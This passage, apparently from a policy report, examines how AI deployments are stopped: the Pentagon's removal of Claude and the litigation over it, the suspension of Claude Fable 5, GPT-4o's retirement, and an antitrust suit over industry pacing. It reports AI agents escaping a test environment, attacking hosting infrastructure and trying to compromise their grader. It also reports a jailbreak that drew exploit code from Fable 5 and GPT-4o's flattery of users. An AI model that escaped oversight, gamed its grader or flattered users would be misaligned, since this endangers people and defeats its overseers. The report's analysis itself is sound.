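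The proposal has acknowledged costs. Patients would pay for both the doctor and the machine, and some might be unable to afford care that a machine alone could have provided. "Meaningful" is vague, and the proposal leaves the definition to the courts. A harder problem is that the doctor may not add anything. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4. A doctor who reviews a model's work without improving it provides a fallback only if she stays able to do the work herself.

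Radiologists who dismiss a correct AI warning may be less likely to be found liable if they first read the scan without AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 mock jurors a case in which a radiologist dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, 74.7 percent of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 percent when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it.

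An unaided first reading keeps the radiologist in practice and gives the hospital a running comparison between its doctors and its model, which it would need if it ever had to switch the model off. But it also takes some of the time that AI was supposed to save. The experiment suggests that hospitals could recover part of the expense of that extra time in court, but only when the radiologist overrules a correct model, and a hospital can avoid those cases more cheaply by telling its radiologists to defer to the model.

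## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

Froomkin and colleagues argue that a hospital that depends on diagnostic AI could easily change suppliers but could not go back to human diagnosis. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, changed suppliers in 2026. It removed the language model Claude from its systems in about seven months, during a war with Iran, because Claude's maker, Anthropic, would not accept its contract terms. Rival companies' models took over the work.

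### From a $200 million contract to a ban

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts Judge Rita Lin set out in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026). Late that year Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that, until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

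Anthropic's loosened usage policy for the military allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025, during talks about a wider rollout, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

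Pentagon officials also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", barring it from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. On the 27th President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase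 them out, and Hegseth announced the designation. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove the products within 180 days, by 1 September.

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon depended on Claude so heavily that Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, even though he was calling the company a threat to national security.

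### Why the removal was slow

The model itself was easy to change, but everything people had built around it took time. A source close to Palantir, the data-analysis company that hosted Claude on the classified networks, told Scientific American, "It's simple to swap out the models."

Much of this was in Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts used Maven to arrange satellite images and drone footage, then passed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. A Reuters report in Air Force Times in March said developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows (automated series of tasks). Palantir would have to replace the model and then rebuild parts of its software.

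Any replacement also needed recertification, the security review that a changed system must pass before it can run on a classified or military network. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that this could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". The Pentagon finished sooner than Saunders estimated. It approves systems for its own networks, so it could presumably hurry when its leadership wanted to, and within hours of the ban OpenAI had announced an agreement to put its models on those networks.

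Users also needed retraining, which the share of systems moved does not measure. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who had worked with Claude for months knew which prompts worked badly and which answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Users with the most customised workflows had the most to relearn.

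A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were deliberately "slow-rolling" the move away from Claude because they were still using it to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors were deciding whether to switch straight to a rival or to remove Claude in a way that would let them return to it quickly.

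That bet was reasonable at the time. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and according to news reports the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. David had argued that a keyboard layout could win partly because people expected it to. In this case, people were less willing to invest in a replacement because they expected Claude to come back.

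Other staff complied at once and lost work as a result. One official told Reuters that staff were now using tools like Microsoft Excel to do by hand some tasks that Claude had done, such as searching large datasets. The official called the change wasteful. Developers also lost agents they had built to sift large amounts of data.

Lockheed Martin, which makes military aircraft and missiles, expected little trouble. It told the Associated Press that it was "not dependent on any single LLM vendor" for any part of its work (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

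### Conflicting accounts of Maven

Claude was still in use when the 1 September deadline passed. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the move was done and the rest would be finished by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". On 5 October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

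The BBC had asked about Claude after several people told it that the model was still in wide use. Its report, which the Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre carried in Spanish, cited people who said that the Pentagon had used Claude until the previous week for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. They said that Claude was part of Maven, through which staff had used it to collect and analyse intelligence. Kahn, whom the BBC also interviewed, took the delay as evidence that such systems are not "plug and play".

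Some late use is consistent with Michael's figures. If the Pentagon had moved 90 percent in the 195 days to 10 September and kept up the same pace, it would have finished around 2 October. The accounts therefore conflict mainly over Maven. The BBC's sources did not say how much of the last weeks' use went through it, and Palantir could have moved most of Maven's work to new models while some analysts kept Claude for certain tasks. Michael had led the negotiations and had an interest in making the exit look easy. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous and included former officials and contractors, who may not have known the current state of every system. The two accounts do not establish when Claude left Maven, but under either one the Pentagon missed its own deadline by about five weeks.

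### One vendor replaced by several

The Pentagon broke its vendor lock-in faster than the Post Office could with Horizon, partly because rival companies already sold language models that could do the work, while the Post Office needed software built for its branches. The Pentagon also did not have to admit wrongdoing, since Hegseth could present the removal of Claude as the vendor's fault, whereas the Australian government had to concede that the debts it had claimed from people were unlawful when it ended Robodebt.

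The removal took tools away from analysts, developers and contractors, who could slow the change but couldn't prevent it. The people who ordered it lost no tools themselves, and Hegseth gained a department in which no supplier could refuse a lawful use. In most of the report's other cases, the people with the authority to stop a system had their own reasons to keep it.

The Pentagon's dependence on AI in general remained. By September OpenAI's and xAI's models were running in Maven, and the Pentagon had contracts with Google too. An official at the conference where Michael spoke told Vincent that he would not let his staff bring any product into his office unless they had run it through AI at least once. The Pentagon never tried to do this work without AI, so apart from the complaints about Excel, the case offers little evidence of how hard that would have been. Its leaders show no sign of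 wanting to stop using AI, and by the strict definition a technology that people would choose again is not locked in. Each workflow that staff rebuild on a new model would still make it harder for a later administration to stop using AI if it wanted to.

Michael thought the Pentagon's mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, was being "solely reliant on one model". He said the same thing would have happened if that model had been Google's Gemini and had fallen behind its rivals. Having several suppliers protects the military if one refuses a task, raises its prices or stops improving. It protects much less against a fault that all the models share. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so replacing it did not reduce the risk from opacity.

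It is unclear how much quality the Pentagon lost or gained. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. In March a contractor had complained to Reuters that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the models less than the military platform, which could not run agents or work inside email.

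### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. The cases ended in opposite results within a month.

| | California trial court, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, enacted after a 2010 review of foreign threats to military networks | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
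| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | the same, but with "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" at the end |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Cause of the ban | Retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

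Lin's ruling depended largely on what Anthropic could do to Claude once it was on a military network. Michael had written in a memo on 2 March that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the model does not change after delivery and that the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see the military's prompts. An improved version is a new model that the Pentagon and cloud companies must test before anyone uses it. The usage policy was a contractual promise that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

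Lin wrote that the government then dropped its claim that Anthropic had such access, which left only its distrust of a company that had criticised it in the press. She found that punishing Anthropic for this criticism violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and that the government had denied Anthropic the due process it was owed beforehand. In her view, the emails and the talks about Mythos were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

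The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) covered Anthropic's training of Claude as well as the question of access. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic had acted from "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 Act depends on what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority counted that training as manipulating how the product works. Such refusals had already affected government users in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model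 and could in theory supply updates, although the government no longer argued that the company could tamper with the deployed version.

The majority rejected the retaliation claim because of the timeline, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon expanded its business with the company, and the Pentagon acted only when contract talks failed. The law also requires a finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and on this point the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon still went on using Claude for about seven months after Hegseth announced the designation.

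Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of "manipulate". She argued that the word, read beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", covers only subversive or deceptive acts, and that Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, quotes her at length and shares her view in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Because Henderson would have decided the case on the statute, she did not rule on the free-speech claim.

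Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling extends the Act to almost every government contractor. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the court to rehear this case because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when he wrote. In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but not from the rest of the government.

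### What a provider risks by keeping control

On the Pentagon's classified networks, Anthropic had already lost a provider's usual power to stop its system. It kept only the restrictions it had trained into the model and those it had written into its contracts, and the appeals court allowed the government to treat those as a security risk. A provider with a working remote shut-off would presumably have a weaker defence, since the Act also covers the risk that someone may "deny" the use of a product. Lawyers at National Law Review noted that the same reasoning could reach a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay, or one that can push updates to its application. These are extrapolations, and the government would still have to find that national security required the exclusion, but the majority deferred heavily to Hegseth on that question.

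One response is to give the customer a model that only the customer can turn off. This gives the military continuity, but if the provider later discovers a dangerous fault, it can only warn the Pentagon and offer a new version. The provider then has the evidence that would raise *p* in the stopping condition, but the decision to stop is made by a deployer that faces a high *S* and may be at war.

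A provider can also keep its restrictions and accept exclusion. Anthropic has claimed that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It could afford this better than most companies. More than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March, and the appeals court noted reports that the company's valuation had since passed $900 billion. A supplier that sold mainly to the military would find it much harder to keep its restrictions. The ban also affects a provider's sales to contractors, who must keep its products out of their Pentagon work. Some may find it simpler to drop the products altogether.

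Providers can still negotiate limits in some cases. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility. After a public backlash, it amended its agreement to add protections against surveillance, and the Pentagon did not designate the company a risk. The outcome therefore depends as much on the judgment of the officials in charge as on the content of a provider's restrictions.

Katsas had a serious reason for deferring to those officials, since "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause an operation to fail. That danger is greatest when a military relies on one model, as the Pentagon did in February. With several models installed, the Pentagon could switch to another when one refused a task, and it could more easily accept a supplier that kept some power to refuse. It is unlikely to accept one under its current policy, because in January Hegseth ordered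 that the "any lawful use" clause be added to every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services.

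## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude. On the evening of 12 June 2026, after an order from the US Commerce Department, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from every customer in less than five hours. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o just as abruptly, then restored it within days because users protested. Both companies ran the models on servers they controlled, so they could switch them off at will. How long each stop lasted depended mostly on who had ordered it and whether users would accept another model instead.

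### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners who defend computer systems. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

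The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Many requests come from other companies' programs, whose users Anthropic never sees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls on the nationality of users.

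There was no time to build such a check. A customer later claimed in a lawsuit that the deadline was around 90 minutes, with civil and criminal penalties for missing it, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. If so, the deadline passed shortly before 7 pm. The outage tracker IsDown lists Anthropic's suspension notice at 8:50 pm, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who logged his own requests, was still getting answers at 9:59 pm.

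After that, Willison got an error message telling him to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026), from the newsletter This week in Claude, reports that new sessions in Anthropic's own apps opened on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, but programs that asked for Fable 5 by name failed. Amazon's cloud service withdrew both models in all regions at Anthropic's request. A firm's disruption that night depended partly on whether a programmer had written the model's name into the code. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* explains that when the reseller's software chose the model for a customer, it skipped Fable 5 and carried on, but customers who had specified Fable 5 got an error.

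A substitute also needs spare capacity. IsDown's log lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 pm, four minutes after Willison's last answer from Fable 5. The log doesn't include a cause, and Opus 4.8 had trouble earlier that week too, so the timing may be a coincidence.

### The evidence for the order

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. This one largely involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later said the evidence came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

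Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but denied that it mattered. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to all developers would halt almost every new release. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the product was slightly more restrictive when customers eventually got it back.

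This argument concerns *H* in the stopping condition. If hackers can get the same help from models already on sale, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents very little harm. The argument is persuasive on the public evidence, but nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later credited the company with "significant progress" in addressing the risks, so he evidently thought the danger was real. However, Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

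The insurer in the worked example kept a faulty model because most of the harm fell on other people. In the Commerce Department's case, the cost of stopping, *S*, fell on others, including Anthropic and its customers. An authority that bears none of *S* can act on a very small *p* without loss to itself. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was evaluating the models. The order therefore interrupted work that might have found real faults.

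Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. The scale is voluntary and would not bind the Commerce Department.

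### When the models came back

Accounts of Fable 5's return conflict. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the model was back on 19 June with stricter filters. Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, likewise wrote that Anthropic had restored it with nationality checks. On 22 June the consultancy published a correction, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026), saying it could not substantiate its earlier report.

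Anthropic's own records settle the question. The log in Anthropic's *Release notes* has a suspension on 12 June, a restoration on 1 July and no return in between. The sequence was:

1. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. There were more than 100 of them, according to Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*.
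2. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models.
3. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide. Access through the big cloud companies was to follow as soon as possible.

Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly nineteen days, about six times as long as it had been on sale. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could approve its users by name.

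### Legion's lawsuit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes software to help lawyers draft documents and manage cases, sued the US government in federal court in Washington. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have cut them off even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. In its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a "contractual right and license to access and use Fable 5 model" and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

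Its legal argument was stronger than its account of the harm. The Commerce Department had used export law because there was no law designed for stopping an AI model. Its letter told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export the two models. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a model releases technology by answering a question, since users never see its weights or source code. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

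The government's best counterargument is distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But export law already allows a similar risk, because its rule on releases to foreigners within the country doesn't cover programs in the form that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can work back from them to the source code.

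Legion wanted the court to cancel the order and, in the meantime, to suspend it with a preliminary injunction. In March Judge Lin had suspended the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic in this way, five months before she ruled on the case itself, as Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reported. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a party that wants a preliminary injunction must show four things:

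- It is likely to win the case.
- It is likely to suffer irreparable harm before the case ends.
- The balance of hardship favours it.
- The injunction would serve the public interest.

Irreparable harm is harm that a later payment could not make up for. In the federal courts in Washington, lost revenue generally counts as irreparable only if it threatens the survival of the business, which probably explains why Legion chose the word "existential".

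That would have been hard to prove after three days of use. Any product Legion was selling to lawyers on 8 June did not use Fable 5, and Anthropic's other models still worked. According to TechRadar's account of the complaint, Legion was still integrating Fable 5 into its products when the order came. In December 2025 Alexi Technologies, another legal AI company, asked the same court for emergency relief because it had lost access to a supplier's updated data. The court called its harm "too speculative", according to the law firm Proskauer (2025).

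Legion argued that AI was advancing so fast that it could never regain the ground it lost to competitors during a suspension. Rivals that also used Claude lost Fable 5 on the same evening, so Legion was at a disadvantage only against companies using other suppliers' best models. Even so, the argument does not depend on the retraining and rebuilt software that made Claude hard to remove from the Pentagon. From the first day, a company that sells software built on the newest model has a contract and can say that losing that model would be ruinous. Legal objections to a stop can therefore start well before anyone depends on the system in practice.

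Legion stressed that Anthropic had acted only under threat of penalties, and it did not sue the company. A provider that withdrew a model voluntarily would have no order to cite, and a customer with the same contract might sue the provider instead.

Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, a lawyer at the firm, said the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". The case ended without answering that question, and the Commerce Department could send another such letter. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had said he sued because of that risk, and thought OpenAI or another company could be next, according to Business Standard.

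### GPT-4o and attachment to one model

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after users objected strongly. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had grown attached to the model, which was agreeable to the point of flattery. According to OpenAI (2026), subscribers wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

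These are separate complaints. Someone who uses a model to brainstorm depends on a function, and can switch to any model that does it well enough once they have adjusted their habits. Someone attached to GPT-4o wants that model, so a better one from the same company or a rival doesn't help. Competition between suppliers can end vendor lock-in, but it gives an attached user nothing to move to. Attachment also spreads differently from dependence on a function, because each person forms it alone and losing the model disrupts nobody else's work. Sourbut had expected emotional attachment to make some AI systems hard to stop, and users' defence of GPT-4o in August 2025 is a clear example, although the model had a close and more capable replacement.

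In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT running on GPT-4o had encouraged him. Seven more suits followed in November, accusing OpenAI of releasing the model too soon and making it dangerously flattering. Unlike Legion, which went to court because it had lost a model, these families sued over what a model had allegedly done while it was running. The suits put OpenAI under legal pressure to drop GPT-4o while it was under commercial pressure to keep it, sometimes because of the same trait.

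On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had used the feedback from August to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and to let users adjust a model's warmth and enthusiasm. It added that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1 percent figure probably understates the attachment. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so if the figure is a share of all users, most of the people counted could not have chosen the model. If one user in twenty paid, for instance, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. Even 0.1 percent is 100,000 people for every hundred million users. But most people had formed new habits within six months, so the delay made the final removal much easier.

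OpenAI gave individuals 15 days' notice. Organisations had 64 days, until 3 April, to keep using GPT-4o in their custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Old conversations continued on successor models. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, so in the terms used here OpenAI had withdrawn it from ChatGPT but not yet retired it for good. Users who had settled on GPT-5.1 as the warmer replacement lost that too on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o was withdrawn from ChatGPT.

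GPT-4o has stayed out of ChatGPT since its second removal. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, a help page updated after the release of GPT-5.5, still lists the model as removed, though OpenAI lets organisations keep some other older models for a limited time.

### What a substitute does to the cost of stopping

The three removals compare as follows:

| | Fable 5, June 2026 | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 |
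|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Commerce Department | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Notice to users | Hours at most | Almost none | 15 days, or 64 for custom GPTs in organisations |
| Substitute | Opus 4.8, weaker but half the price | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, with adjustable warmth |
| Who objected | Anthropic, Legion, researchers, members of Congress | Subscribers | The few remaining users |
| Did it hold? | Yes, until the government lifted the controls | No | Yes, in ChatGPT |

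Objections seem to have mattered most when they came from the decision-maker's own customers. OpenAI reversed its withdrawal of GPT-4o for subscribers within days. Researchers signed open letters about Fable 5, and on 18 June House members from both parties wrote to demand the order's legal justification, but the models stayed off for nearly two more weeks while Anthropic negotiated and built its new filter. The letters and the lawsuit may have hurried the government, but nothing in the public record shows that they did.

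Notice affected the Fable 5 stop less than one might expect, because Opus 4.8 was ready. Anthropic had built Fable 5 from the start to pass requests that its safeguards blocked to the older model. *This week in Claude* reports that Fable 5 solved 80.3 percent of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, and Opus 4.8 solved 69.2 percent.

Suppose a software firm has 100 such tasks, each costing $30 to attempt with Fable 5 or $15 with Opus 4.8, and pays an engineer $200 to do each task the model fails. The firm spends $6,940 with Fable 5 and $7,660 with Opus 4.8, only about 10 percent more, because Opus 4.8's lower price offsets much of the cost of its extra failures. Without a model, the firm would pay engineers $20,000. These totals exclude the cost of adjusting prompts and retesting, and are accurate only if the firm notices every failure and still has the engineers.

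Stopping a model can also be pointless if a close substitute is available. Opus 4.8 could easily replace Fable 5 because it did nearly everything Fable 5 did, including, according to Anthropic, finding the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If the danger was the ability to find them, the order moved customers from one model that had it to another. Stopping one model does the most good when the fault is specific to that model, as the families suing OpenAI alleged of GPT-4o's flattery. But some users were attached to the manner the lawsuits called dangerous, so a replacement without it would not have satisfied them.

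## The antitrust suit against an AI slowdown

The order that took Fable 5 from Anthropic's customers for nearly nineteen days left Anthropic's rivals free to keep training and releasing models. A provider that withdraws a faulty model loses more when its rivals are about to launch better ones. Slowing development can therefore make systems already in use easier to stop, though it does not stop them itself.

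Suppose a provider earns $100 million a month from a model and suspects it has a fault that would cost $400 million (the figures are invented). Withdrawing the model for a month would lose $100 million in sales, so it makes financial sense if the fault is more than 25 percent likely to be real. If a rival launches a better model during that month and a tenth of the customers leave for a year, the provider loses another $120 million and the threshold rises to 55 percent. If the rival's model is less impressive and only half as many customers leave, the threshold is 40 percent.

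Companies could reduce this pressure by agreeing to slow down together. But American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors. In September 2026, a group of subscribers sued four leading AI companies, claiming they had made an illegal agreement.

### The pacing statements

In July 2026, senior staff at several major AI companies signed a statement calling on governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, a phrase that Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes from the complaint.

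That month about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment. Hundreds attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight.

Anthropic's chief executive gave this incident as one of his two reasons for a slowdown in an essay on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. He was not asking companies to halt training. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and proposed three steps:

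1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

The antitrust problem lies in the second step. According to Holland & Knight, it may cover the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging". He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

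Three rivals responded the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. The antitrust lawyer Miller (2026) wrote in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the rivals had endorsed "variations" on the plan.

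### What the subscribers claim

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, seeking to represent all paying US subscribers to those services. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that the agreement consisted largely of the leaders' statements of 12 September, though they trace the coordination back to July. They say that an agreement among the main rivals to progress more slowly than they would under competition harms consumers by making a paid subscription less valuable.

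The plaintiffs object to a private pact that takes the place of public rules, calling it a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". They accept that a company may slow its own work for safety reasons, as OpenAI did when it paused some training after the July incident. They also accept that companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements control its safety.

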